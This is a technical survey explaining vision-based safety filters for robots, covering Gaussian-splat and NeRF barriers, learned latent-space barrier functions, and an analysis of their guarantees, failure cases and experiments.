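Chen and colleagues wanted a map as detailed as a photograph that a drone could build in flight. They use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene by hundreds of thousands of blurred ellipsoids, each with a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity. A computer can render images from such a map, but their filter, SAFER-Splat, uses only the ellipsoids' geometry. For a drone of radius r and a buffer m, each ellipsoid has its own barrier:

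h = (distance from the drone's centre to the ellipsoid)² − (r + m)².

The distance from a point to an ellipsoid has no simple formula, but computing it reduces to finding one unknown number. A graphics card can find this number for all the ellipsoids at once by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Formulas then give the first and second derivatives of h.

A Gaussian fades out gradually, so where its ellipsoid ends is partly a matter of choice. Chen and colleagues describe the ellipsoid that contains 99% of a Gaussian as its minimal geometry, but their filter uses the one-standard-deviation ellipsoid, which is about 3.4 times smaller in every direction. The buffer therefore has to cover some of the object itself, as well as errors in the map and in the drone's position.

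A drone controls its acceleration, so the filter constrains the acceleration, using a second constant γ₂, to keep h from falling faster than γ₁h. Chen and colleagues prove that braking at (γ₁ + γ₂) times the present speed satisfies the resulting conditions for all the ellipsoids at once. If γ₁ + γ₂ is at most the maximum acceleration divided by the maximum speed, the drone can always brake this hard.

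For a drone limited to 2 m/s and 4 m/s², the sum can be at most 2 per second. Braking this way from top speed takes 1 m, twice the distance needed at full braking.

Safety depends on the drone's velocity as well as its position, although Chen and colleagues state the theorem for any position outside the ellipsoids. Suppose this drone is flying at 2 m/s when an obstacle 30 cm ahead first appears on the map. The quadratic program still has a solution, but the drone will hit the obstacle because it needs at least 50 cm to stop. The guarantee also requires h to be falling no faster than γ₁h when the filter starts and whenever the map gains a new obstacle.

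Knowing one action that satisfies every condition also speeds up the calculation, because it makes redundant conditions easy to find. The filter discards about 99.9% of them. In simulated scenes with up to 500,000 ellipsoids, the filter was 20 to 50 times faster than the method of Tong and colleagues, which renders the next image with a neural radiance field. The filter also had fewer and smaller violations. However, Chen and colleagues measured these violations against a detailed Gaussian map, which they considered the best reconstruction available. This probably favours the filter that uses the same kind of map.

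They then flew a small drone in three real scenes while a pilot repeatedly tried to crash it. The drone sent images, depth measurements and position estimates over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which built the map and corrected the pilot's commands 15 times a second. The drone never crashed, but in two of the scenes h briefly fell below zero, with violations of 1 to 4 mm. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the drone not following the corrected commands exactly, probably because of the air currents its rotors create near obstacles.

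The filter needs only a proposed action, which can come from any source. Chen and colleagues list as future work replacing the pilot with a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and using the filter on that model's actions.

### Learning the barrier's slope from images

*Safe Control using Vision-based Control Barrier Function (V-CBF)* (Abdi, Raja and Ghabcheloo, 2023) gets the barrier from colour-and-depth images without building a map of the surroundings. According to *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the method starts with a model that divides the image into safe and unsafe regions. A *conditional generative adversarial network*, which learns to turn one image into another, then estimates how the divided image changes with the robot's position. Multiplying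 this estimate by the robot's velocity gives the rate of change of the barrier function h.

The network supplies the derivative that cameras otherwise lack, and the method works for obstacles of any shape. Abdi and colleagues demonstrated it on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. In *Vision-based Cost Maps for Safe Autonomous Navigation*, Raja (2023) compared several ways of turning the unsafe regions into a map with the properties a barrier needs, and ran the method on an industrial robot.

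There is no bound on the network's error for a new image. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the network predicts half the true slope of h, the filter lets the robot approach an obstacle twice as fast, but the permitted speed still drops to zero as h does. An error in direction is much worse. If the network predicts that turning left raises h when it actually lowers h, the filter may steer the robot into the obstacle. OGM-CBF, which Raja and Ghabcheloo later developed with others, calculates the slope from a map, so no network has to learn it.

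### Moving objects, glass and unseen space

Most of these filters assume that the scene is static. If a person walks towards a robot at 1.5 m/s, then after a step of 0.1 s they are 15 cm closer than the shifted scan predicts. Dawson and colleagues argue that their filter recovers from a change in the scene as long as h stays positive. But a filter that treats the person as stationary predicts that a robot standing still will keep its whole margin, so it never makes the robot back away while h is positive, and the person can walk right up to it.

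Maps can also retain obstacles that are no longer there. The distance function of Das and colleagues has no way to remove old obstacles, so the robot may keep avoiding a box that someone has carried away. Raja and colleagues assume that everything the robot has observed stays in place. Chen and colleagues say their map may be inaccurate when objects move.

Clear glass is a hazard even in a still scene. Most of a laser beam passes through the pane and reflects off whatever is behind it, so a lidar may measure 4 m of free space in front of a robot that is 50 cm from a glass door. Shifting those points correctly doesn't help. A map built from them also marks the doorway as free. A depth camera can fail in the same way if it matches features seen through the glass.

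The robot also has to move through space it hasn't yet observed. Chen and colleagues switched on their filter only after 5 to 30 seconds of flight, when the map contained something to avoid. Raja and colleagues' proof holds only if every obstacle is either already on the map or too far away to matter. *Splat-CBF* (2026) combines a barrier on Gaussian maps with a controller that looks for informative views, so that the robot fills in its map as it moves.

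### Risks that distance doesn't measure

A signed distance function treats a cushion and a kitchen knife alike. Zheng and colleagues try to correct this by giving every object a risk score from 0 to 1. The score combines the energy of the object's motion, the energy it would release by falling, how sharp it is, and how hot it appears to be. Their system estimates these from camera images and lidar, using, for example, an object's outline for sharpness and visible steam or flames for heat.

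If the four factors have scores r₁ to r₄, the total is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

The total score feeds into a Poisson-type barrier. A higher score strengthens a field that pushes the robot away from the object, so the robot slows down earlier or takes a wider path.

Zheng and colleagues compared the system with Safe-SAGE, an earlier barrier filter that considers an obstacle's type but doesn't estimate these physical risks. In simulation, the robot went around a shallow hole in the floor with the new system but fell in with Safe-SAGE. It also kept farther from a person carrying a steaming pot when the score included the pot than when Safe-SAGE detected only the person. These are individual runs, and Zheng and colleagues leave tests on a real robot to future work.

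The scores varied more with sharpness than with speed. They averaged 0.709 for 50 sharp objects and 0.576 for 50 blunt ones. When the robot passed a stationary object at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s, the average score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463, although collision energy grows sixteenfold over that range. One possible reason is that a factor with no usable evidence counts as 0.25, and two such factors alone bring the total to 0.44.

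Even an accurate score wouldn't change what the barrier certifies. In the Poisson construction, h is zero at the surface of each occupied region, however dangerous the object is. The score affects how the robot approaches a hot pot, but the safety theorem guarantees only that the robot doesn't touch it.

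## Rendering the next image before acting

A robot with a 3D map of its surroundings can render the image its camera would record after a proposed action and check a barrier on that image before moving. Tong and colleagues call this single-step visual foresight in *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions*, a 2023 robotics conference paper. Their map is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores a scene and can render it from viewpoints the camera hasn't visited. The method uses the rendered image to compute the left side of the discrete barrier condition.

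### How a NeRF renders colour and depth

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) trains a network on photographs of a single scene. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a *density*, which is the probability, per unit of distance, that a ray of light stops at that point. The density depends only on the point, so the scene has the same shape from every view. The colour can also vary with the direction, which lets the network reproduce highlights on shiny surfaces.

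To render a pixel, the computer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and samples points along it. Suppose the i-th point has density σᵢ and the next one is a distance sᵢ farther on. A ray that gets as far as the i-th point stops there with probability aᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢsᵢ). The point's weight is this probability multiplied by the chance that the ray gets so far:

wᵢ = aᵢ · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aᵢ₋₁).

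The pixel's colour is the weighted sum of the colours at the sampled points. The same weighted sum of the points' distances from the camera gives the pixel's depth. For example, if the points are at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m and the ray stops at them with probability 0.1, 0.8 and 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18, and the depth is 1.11 m.

Because the rendered depth is an average, it can be wrong at the edges of objects. If half of a ray's weight falls on a chair leg at 0.5 m and half on a wall at 2.5 m, the rendered depth is 1.5 m, where there is no surface. Neighbouring pixels whose rays hit the leg squarely usually show its true distance. A thin object that the map has blurred may have no such pixels, and then the smallest depth in the image is too large.

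The computer trains the network by rendering pixels from the photographs' viewpoints and adjusting the network to reduce the squared difference in colour between the rendered and photographed pixels. This requires knowing where the camera was for each photograph. Mildenhall and colleagues needed one to two days on a graphics card to train a network for one scene. Rendering one image then took 150 to 200 million evaluations of the network and about 30 seconds. A robot that acts ten times a second makes 300 decisions in that time.

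### Building the map and locating the camera

Tong and colleagues use *NICE-SLAM* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a faster system designed for *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM), the task of building a map while working out where the camera is on it. The system stores the scene in grids of learned numbers, and small networks turn the numbers around a point into a colour and an occupancy, the probability that the point is inside something. This occupancy replaces aᵢ in the formula above. Each number affects only the area around it, so the computer can update only the part of the map in front of the camera.

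The camera supplies colour and depth images. For each new image, *tracking* holds the map fixed and adjusts the camera's estimated position and direction until the rendered image matches the real one. *Mapping* adjusts the map to match a selection of images, holding the camera positions fixed until its last stage, which also corrects some of them. Each step relies on the other's results, so a mistake in either can carry over to the other.

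Zhu and colleagues report that, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, tracking takes 47 milliseconds and mapping takes 130. They keep these times short by comparing only 200 pixels for tracking and 1,000 for mapping, and in most of their tests they update the map only every fifth image.

These times are still long for a filter that has a tenth of a second per decision. Chen and colleagues state that Tong and colleagues' filter needs a map trained in advance because NICE-SLAM is too slow to run during operation. That would restrict the filter to places already mapped, an objection Das and colleagues raise against most work that derives distances from NeRFs.

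### One step of the filter

At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It updates the map and the estimated camera position from the latest image.
2. It uses the robot's dynamics to predict where the camera would be after the nominal action.
3. It renders the depth image from that position.
4. It calculates h for the rendered image and the present one. If the barrier condition holds, the robot carries out the nominal action.
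5. Otherwise, it draws random candidate actions, repeats the prediction for each one, and picks a permitted candidate close to the nominal action.

The filter has no formula for how the smallest depth varies with the action, so it can't solve a quadratic program and has to search at random instead.

The barrier h is the smallest depth minus the required clearance. For a robot that controls its acceleration, β times the speed is also subtracted. Suppose such a robot is driving straight at a wall at speed v and h has reached zero. The depth shrinks at the rate v, while braking at a deceleration a raises h at the rate βa, so the robot must decelerate at v/β or more to keep h from falling. With β = 1 second, as in the tests, a robot travelling at 2 m/s must be able to brake at 2 m/s².

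If the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², the barrier condition fails at speeds above 1 m/s, even in some situations where the robot could stop in time. For example, at 1.5 m/s and h = 0, the robot is 1.5 m from the clearance limit and needs only 1.125 m to stop. But even under full braking, h initially falls by 0.5 m per second, so no action satisfies the condition. A designer would have to cap the speed at β times the available deceleration or provide an emergency stop for such cases.

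The speed term also ignores the direction of travel. A robot driving alongside a wall at 1 m/s must stay a metre farther away than the required clearance, just as if it were driving straight at the wall.

### Driving at a wall

Tong and colleagues tested the filter in one simulated room, where a nominal policy drove the robot at 1 m/s towards a wall 2.5 m away. The filter made ten decisions a second, and the published curves average five runs. The robot stopped short of the wall, and the filter intervened only within 0.25 m of it.

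This agrees with the wall calculation for a clearance of 0.1 m and α = 0.5, in which the filter starts to slow the robot once it is less than 0.3 m away. At full speed the robot moves 0.1 m per step, so it can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3 m away when the filter first slows it.

They then varied the clearance and α. With clearances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 m, the smallest distance in each run closely matched the clearance. With α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the largest correction was greater for smaller α. They attribute this to the filter not intervening until the last moment. The clearance in the second comparison is 0.5 m in the text but 0.1 m in the figure's caption. The discrepancy shouldn't affect the size of the corrections, because the condition depends only on the remaining margin.

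The result for α is a little puzzling. If the nominal policy keeps commanding 1 m/s, an exact filter eventually reduces the speed to zero whatever α is, so its largest correction is always 1 m/s. The differences may come from the random candidates, some of which make the robot reverse.

In the version with acceleration, the corrections grew gradually as the robot sped up towards the wall, and the robot again stayed safe. All of these tests use the easiest obstacle, a flat wall straight ahead. Even for that wall, five runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 52%.

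The comparison method was NeRF-Navigation, a planner from *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World* (Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues, 2021) for robots with a NeRF trained in advance. The planner adjusts a series of waypoints to reduce the sum of an estimated collision risk and a penalty for control effort. It estimates the risk by multiplying the density at each of a set of points on the robot's body by the distance that point travels, then adding up the results. Because the planner penalizes collision risk but doesn't rule out collisions, it may choose a path with some risk of one if the safer path takes much more effort.

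In the first test, NeRF-Navigation let the robot crash. In the test with acceleration, it kept the robot safe, but only by making large corrections that also made the robot overly cautious. NeRF-Navigation took more than 80 seconds to choose an action. The filter took 0.01 seconds when the nominal action was safe and 0.095 seconds to evaluate ten candidates. Tong and colleagues explain that NeRF-Navigation works on a whole path and queries the NeRF more than a thousand times, while the filter looks one step ahead and needs one query per candidate.

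The planner may be faster than this comparison suggests. *CATNIPS* (2023), by some of the same researchers as NeRF-Navigation, reports that NeRF-Navigation takes about 2 seconds to replan during operation. The time may be shorter than in the comparison because a planner can start from its previous path. *CATNIPS* reports 0.3 seconds for its own planner, which also limits the probability of collision. It also points out that the two approaches can be combined, with a planner choosing the route and a filter checking the individual steps.

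Chen and colleagues later tested the filter of Tong and colleagues under harder conditions. They used a NeRF trained by a different method and simulated 100 flights in each of five scenes. The filter failed completely in a model of Stonehenge and produced only a few valid flights in two other scenes. These results don't show which part of the method caused the failures. The robot moved in three dimensions among arches and statues, so the filter had to choose from a more complicated set of permitted actions than at a flat wall.

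### Why the filter uses depth instead of density

A NeRF stores a density at every point, so it would be quicker to look this up than to render an image. Tong and colleagues tried this with a barrier that, in the sign convention used here, is

h = c − density at the robot's position.

They based the constant c on densities measured near the walls. With c = 30, the filter didn't intervene even when the robot reached the wall, and c = 40 gave a similar result. With c = 20, the filter couldn't find a permitted action. Their density map shows high values at some obstacles but unremarkable values near the walls.

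Images constrain the density only loosely. A layer 10 cm thick with a density of 30 per metre stops 95% of the light, and so does a layer 1 cm thick with a density of 300 per metre. From the front, both look like a solid wall, and their rendered depths differ by only a few centimetres, but a density threshold that suits one doesn't suit the other. Density also gives no advance warning of a wall, because it should be close to zero in open air whether the nearest wall is 2 m or 20 cm away.

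NeRF-Navigation also relies on density, so its crash in the first test may have been due more to this particular map than to the planner. In their own simulations, Adamkiewicz and colleagues checked the planned paths against the true shapes of the obstacles and found that the planner worked despite differences between the NeRF and the real scene.

### What rendering adds

The NeRF can render colour, but the filter used only depth. Tong and colleagues included colour images to illustrate the runs. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a rendered colour image is good enough for a safety decision. A barrier on colour images would also need a way to judge from an image whether the robot is safe.

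For surfaces already in view, the robot can predict enough without a NeRF. If the camera moves a distance s without turning, the depth of each visible point changes by at most s, so the smallest depth among those points falls by at most s. The filter could therefore use h(now) − s as a pessimistic prediction of the next h. In the main experiment, the robot drives straight at a flat wall, where this prediction is exact, so the experiment can't show any advantage of rendering over subtracting s.

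The subtraction is too cautious when the robot moves in other directions. Suppose a robot is driving parallel to a wall, 15 cm away, and must stay at least 10 cm from it. The subtraction treats the robot as if it were approaching the wall and limits it to 0.25 m/s at α = 0.5. Shifting the measured points, as the lidar filter of Dawson and colleagues does, removes this limit and still doesn't require a NeRF.

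A NeRF becomes useful when the next image will show something that the present one doesn't. If a robot has driven past a chair and is about to turn back towards it, the present image contains no points on the chair to shift. A NeRF that includes the chair can render it before the robot turns. The experiments with the wall don't include a case like this. A map of distances would also include the chair, and the filters of Das and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues can get its distance from such a map without rendering an image.

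The barrier h depends only on the surfaces in the image, so a robot 12 cm from a table can raise h by turning to face the open room. If it then reverses, the filter may let it hit the table, because the filter never renders the view in that direction, even though the map contains the table. If the map is complete, the filter could render extra views to cover blind spots, but each one would leave less time for checking candidate actions.

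### When all ten candidates are unsafe

The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the filter finds an action that satisfies it, and ten random candidates may all fail. Tong and colleagues draw the candidates from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, but leave it unclear whether it is centred on the nominal action or on zero. The table shows how much the choice of centre matters for the wall robot when α = 0.5, the nominal speed is 1 m/s, and each candidate's speed towards the wall has a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

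| Remaining margin h (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | All ten unsafe, centred on 1 m/s | All ten unsafe, centred on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.0008% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 7.7% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0 | 18% | 0.1% |

At the clearance limit, the robot mustn't move any closer to the wall. A candidate sampled around 1 m/s has a 16% chance of being safe, so all ten fail with probability 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. A candidate sampled around zero is safe half the time, so all ten fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Even when sampling around zero, if a nominal policy keeps pushing the robot against the limit for five seconds, or 50 decisions, the chance of at least one failed search is about 5%.

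A simple remedy is to always include standing still among the candidates. If the robot can stop instantly, standing still leaves h unchanged, which satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero and the rendering is accurate. A robot with mass could include full braking instead, but for the barrier with β · speed this works only below the speed limit derived above. The random candidates would then be needed only to find an action closer to the nominal one.

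Choosing among random candidates also only roughly approximates finding the nearest safe action. A drone's velocity has three components, so ten random velocities cover the possibilities very sparsely. The closest permitted candidate may well send the drone sideways or upwards when slowing down would have been enough. Tong and colleagues regard a faster search for safe actions as the most important practical improvement.

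Time is the main constraint. Evaluating ten candidates takes 95 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision, which leaves too little time for tracking, since Zhu and colleagues report that it takes 47 milliseconds. A real robot moving at 1 m/s would also travel almost 10 cm during the evaluation, so the prediction has to start from where the robot will be when the computation ends.

Rendering smaller images would help, as Tong and colleagues suggest, and may reduce safety only slightly at the distances where the filter intervenes. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a chair leg 3 cm thick spans 50 pixels at a distance of 30 cm. In an image a tenth as wide and a tenth as high, the leg still spans 5 pixels, and the computer renders only a hundredth as many pixels in total.

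### Allowing for errors in the rendered depth

The filter treats the rendered depth as correct, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the NeRF could make the filter unsafe. They propose combining a bound on these errors with a measurement-robust barrier.

For a barrier based on the smallest depth, the calculation is simple. Let ĥ(next) be the value of h for the rendered image, and suppose that it differs from the true next value by at most δ. The filter then requires

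ĥ(next) ≥ α · h(now) + δ.

The true next value is at least ĥ(next) − δ, and so at least α · h(now), as the original condition demands.

This makes the robot stop farther away, at the point where standing still only just satisfies the new condition. If the rendering is exact, this is where h = αh + δ, or h = δ/(1 − α). With δ = 5 cm and α = 0.5, the remaining margin is 10 cm, so the wall robot stops 20 cm from the wall instead of 10 cm. If the rendering overestimates the depth by the full 5 cm, the robot stops at 10 cm, and if it underestimates by 5 cm, the robot stops at 30 cm.

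The distance at which the robot stops from the wall rises steeply with α. At α = 0.9, the same 5 cm error makes the robot stop 60 cm away. A large α lets the robot use only a small part of its margin in each step, and the allowance for error comes out of that part. The robot must also be able to reverse, because even standing still violates the condition when it is closer to the wall than its stopping point.

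A less demanding rule also keeps the robot out of the forbidden zone. If ĥ(next) is at least δ, the true next value is at least zero, so the filter could require ĥ(next) to be at least the larger of δ and α · h(now). With an exact rendering and δ = 5 cm, the robot then stops 15 cm from the wall for every α. A rendering error can let the true margin shrink faster than α normally allows, but an error in the present depth measurement no longer affects safety directly, because it changes only how early the robot slows down.

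Either rule needs a trustworthy δ. A bound on individual pixels is enough, because if every rendered pixel is within δ of its true depth, the smallest rendered depth is within δ of the smallest true depth. Zhu and colleagues report average depth errors for eight simulated rooms, ranging from 1.68 cm to 8.92 cm, with an overall average of 3.53 cm. The error at a particular chair leg may be much larger than these averages. Conformal calibration could provide a δ that holds with a chosen probability, but it would require test images from the positions to which the filter actually takes the robot.

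The bound also has to cover errors in the predicted camera position. Zhu and colleagues' system had an average tracking error of 9.63 cm in tests on six real indoor scenes. Some of this error may be harmless, because shifting the map and the estimated position by the same amount doesn't change the distances between the robot and the obstacles.

A single δ is hard to justify for places the camera hasn't seen. Zhu and colleagues' system fills these in from a coarse grid with 2 m wide cells to help locate the camera as it moves into new areas. Such a grid may correctly continue a wall, but it can't reliably fill in a chair behind it. Counting unseen space as occupied would be more cautious for the safety filter.

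### Faster maps and moving objects

Rendering has become faster since the original NeRF. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite a method from 2021 that renders 200 images a second on a graphics card. Tong and colleagues manage about 105 candidates a second. At comparable image sizes, the faster method would roughly double the candidates per decision, from ten to twenty. In the wall example centred on 1 m/s, this would reduce the chance that all candidates are unsafe from 18% to about 3%.

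More recent filters gain speed by skipping the images. They use maps made of Gaussians, which are blurred ellipsoids. Chen and colleagues calculate distances directly from these ellipsoids. *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields* (2026) describes a barrier based on the *average value at risk*, which is the average outcome over a chosen share of the worst cases. In simulation, a filter using this barrier was about 30 to 50 times faster than Chen and colleagues' filter, with comparable safety.

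*SemSafe-3DGS* (2026) also uses a barrier that accounts for uncertainty in the map, but combines the Gaussians smoothly instead of treating each one separately. In four simulated scenes, 98.75% or 99.25% of its runs were safe, depending on how cautious the setting was, compared with 99.5% for the filter of Chen and colleagues. If there were 100 runs per scene, that means five, three and two unsafe runs out of 400, a difference too small to rank the methods. The new barrier kept the robot farther from obstacles on average and needed much less computation. The researchers also used it on a real robot that steers like a car.

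These barriers address map errors that Tong and colleagues leave out, but a risk estimate can be no more accurate than the estimate of the map's uncertainty. An object missing from the map may add nothing to the estimated risk.

NICE-SLAM ignores any pixel whose error is more than ten times the median, to keep moving objects from disturbing its estimate of the camera's position. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a moving object is missing from the rendered colour and depth images. Leaving out moving objects helps the system track the camera, but it is dangerous for a safety filter that relies on the rendered images.

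Suppose a person who isn't in the map steps in front of the robot, 50 cm away. With a required clearance of 10 cm, the current depth image gives h = 0.4 m. The rendered image shows only the wall behind the person, 2 m from the robot, so the filter predicts that h will rise to about 1.8 m after a 10 cm step. It lets the robot continue at full speed and makes the same error at every step until the robot hits the person.

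The pessimistic prediction h(now) − s would prevent this if the person stood still. The filter could calculate both this prediction and the rendered value, then use the smaller one. It would then account for obstacles outside the current view, using the rendered image, and for obstacles missing from the map, using the latest depth image. Using the smaller value would bring back some of the unnecessary caution near walls, though shifting the measured points would avoid most of it.

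If a person keeps walking, the robot also has to predict their movement. Adamkiewicz and colleagues mention versions of NeRF that can render moving and deforming objects, but a recording of a person's past movement doesn't determine their next step. Yoo and colleagues note that the NeRF filter and Chen and colleagues' filter both assume a static world, and that dropping this assumption would require remapping the scene faster than the obstacles move.

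## Filtering in a learned latent space

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets can spill onto the table without the arm hitting anything, so a barrier based on distance gives no warning. Whether they spill depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie inside it. Engineers have no practical formula for either, but anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

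In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues turn such yes-or-no judgements into a barrier function. Their method, LatentCBF, applies the discrete barrier condition to latents instead of images.

### World models and failure labels

A *world model* consists of an encoder, which turns an observation into a latent z, and a learned dynamics model f, which predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The world model learns from unlabeled recordings of the robot moving.

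The recordings for the bag were 735 runs. The nominal policy controlled the arm in some, and in others the actions were random or a person steered. The encoder was DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that stayed unchanged. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A second network learned to predict these numbers one step ahead from the last three steps, the arm's pose and the action. Its training compared each prediction with the encoding of the next recorded image.

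With two cameras, the pose and the action, this latent has 256 patches of 786 numbers each, or 201,216 numbers in total, about half as many as the two colour images. The networks that estimate safety use an average over the patches, which has only 786 numbers and may lack details that matter.

A person then labels each recorded image as a failure or not. A network learns a *margin function* ℓ(z) from these labels, which should be positive for safe latents and negative for failures. The labeling assumes that a failure is visible in the observation. It doesn't require the person to judge how close the bag is to spilling, which would be much harder from a picture.

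### The lowest margin still to come

The margin function ℓ is not yet a barrier, because it can be positive when failure is already unavoidable. If the arm has just swung the bag up by its closed end, no sweets are on the table and ℓ is positive, but it may be too late to stop them falling out. Similarly, a robot that needs room to brake can be some distance from a wall and still be unable to avoid hitting it.

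*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* repairs this by looking ahead. It replaces the margin with a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) }.

V is the lowest margin that the robot will have from now on if it always takes the best available action. For the wall robot with brakes, the margin ℓ is the distance to the wall and the best action is full braking. V is therefore the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is the same barrier as in the classical theory.

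V can serve as a discrete-time barrier because the equation defines V(z) as the smaller of two numbers, the second of which is the best value reachable in one step. At least one action therefore keeps V from falling. If V(z) is at least zero, it is also at least αV(z) for every permitted α, so that action satisfies the barrier condition. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely. If V(z) is negative, αV(z) is greater than V(z), so an action that keeps V from falling may not satisfy the condition, and a filter built on V isn't guaranteed to bring the robot back after a violation.

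Computers can solve the equation on a grid when there are three or four state variables, but not for a latent with hundreds, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate the solution. A network called the *critic* learns Q(z, a), the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes action a now and the best actions afterwards. A second network, the *safety policy*, learns to output the action with the highest Q. Both train on trajectories that the world model predicts, so they can learn without the arm spilling real sweets. These trajectories last at most eight steps because longer predictions become unreliable.

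The version that the critic learns includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where z′ is the next latent. The discount guarantees that the equation has a single solution, but it also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, when it becomes −1. With γ = 0.995, the value is 1 − 2 · 0.995ᵏ, which is positive from k = 139 onwards. The robot is doomed, but V counts its state as safe. In a short task like lifting a bag this probably makes little difference.

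### Switching to a backup policy

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced the *latent safety filter* in 2025. It executes the nominal action if the critic's score for that action is above a small threshold ε, and otherwise switches to the safety policy. Such a filter is called *least restrictive* because it does not override the nominal policy until the last moment.

With the bag, the filter prevents spills but also tends to stop the task. Training rewards the safety policy only for avoiding failure, which it can do by leaving the bag on the table. The nominal policy keeps proposing the same dangerous lift and the filter keeps overriding it, so the arm stalls.

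A barrier filter could instead look for the safe action nearest to the nominal one, perhaps the same movement without its upward part. LatentCBF requires

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (V(z) − ε),

with V(z) calculated as the critic's score for the safety policy's action. At α = 0 this is the same test as in the switching filter. The filters would still differ in the replacement action, since the switching filter always takes the safest one it has.

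Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that using the latent safety filter's existing critic in the new inequality works poorly, for two reasons related to how the critic learns.

### Why a yes-or-no classifier gives a poor barrier

Earlier latent safety filters trained ℓ as a classifier. The version used for comparison limits scores to between −1 and 1, and pushes those of safe images above 0.75 and those of failures below −0.75. The resulting function is nearly flat on both sides of a steep jump.

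If the wall robot had a margin like this, V would be close to 1 wherever the robot could still stop and close to −1 everywhere else. Full speed and full braking would both score about 1 until the robot was within one full-speed step of the point of no return, where the score for full speed would suddenly drop to −1. The scores wouldn't separate a fairly safe action from a risky one until it was almost too late. α would also stop mattering, because a score of 1 passes the test whether the requirement is 0.7 or 0.95.

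In a simulated driving task, raising α from 0.7 to 0.95 left the average correction at 1.3 with the classifier but reduced it from 1.3 to 1.1 with a smoother margin.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also prove a theorem about steepness. Let L_ℓ, L_V and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of the margin, the value and the dynamics. If γL_f is less than 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

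The proof compares V at two nearby states. The difference in V either comes entirely from ℓ, so V is no steeper than ℓ, or is a weighted sum of the difference in ℓ now and the difference in V one step later. In the second case, L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_fL_V, and solving for L_V gives the fraction.

This upper bound shows that a gentle margin keeps the value gentle, but not that a steep margin must produce a steep value. The evidence for the second claim is the behaviour in simulation.

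The condition on L_f is also hard to meet. With γ = 0.995, L_f must be below 1.005, so two nearby states may move apart by at most half a per cent per step. At L_f = 1.004, the value can be almost five times as steep as the margin. If position and heading in radians carry equal weight, a car that moves 0.1 units per step has an L_f of about 1.05, which violates the condition, because a small difference in heading becomes a difference in position. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space and that contact between objects can make the bound weak. The theorem is better read as a reason to try smoother margins than as a guarantee about the finished filter.

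### A smoother margin from the same labels

To smooth the margin without more labels, they borrowed a technique from *Wasserstein generative adversarial networks*. In these image generators, one network scores how real an image looks, and training works better if the score changes gradually.

The training loss for ℓ has three terms. The first raises the average score of safe latents and lowers that of failures. The second penalises differences between the slope of ℓ and a chosen target at points on straight lines between a safe latent and a failed one. Adding the same amount to every score would leave both terms unchanged, so the third penalises scores with the wrong sign to keep the boundary between safe and failed images at a score of zero.

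On 100 simulated runs, the largest single-step change in ℓ fell by 86%, from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines missed cases with false ones, rose slightly from 0.981 to 0.991. The smooth margin rejected fewer safe states than the classifier, but it rated about 7% of the failed states as safe, compared with about 5% for the classifier.

The penalty applies only at sampled points, so it encourages a low Lipschitz constant without guaranteeing one. Some of these points are averages of two latents and may not correspond to any real image. Even a smooth ℓ doesn't measure distance to a spill, because the labels don't show which of two safe images is closer to one. How ℓ ranks safe images depends on how the encoder happens to arrange them.

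### Training on actions the filter will have to judge

The second reason is that the critic's training data usually contains hardly any of the actions the filter has to score. Ordinary training uses mainly actions from the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The filter has to score actions close to the nominal ones, such as dragging the bag across the table, and the critic's scores for these can be badly wrong.

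This matters for a barrier filter, which keeps the critic and relies on its scores, but it hardly matters for most uses of reinforcement learning, where engineers discard the critic once it has trained a good policy.

LatentCBF therefore starts each imagined trajectory from a recorded observation and lets either the safety policy or the nominal policy act, with equal probability, so the designers need the nominal policy before they train the filter. The classical filter works with any nominal policy, but this one may become unreliable if someone later switches to a policy that behaves differently.

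The training also changes what Q measures. In the nominal trajectories, the nominal policy chooses both the current action and the next one, so the critic learns how badly things would go if the robot carried on with the task. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation assumes that the robot switches to the safest actions after one step, which is at least as safe as carrying on. If the critic learns the scores accurately, they should therefore be cautious for nominal actions.

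### Checking 7,600 actions in ten milliseconds

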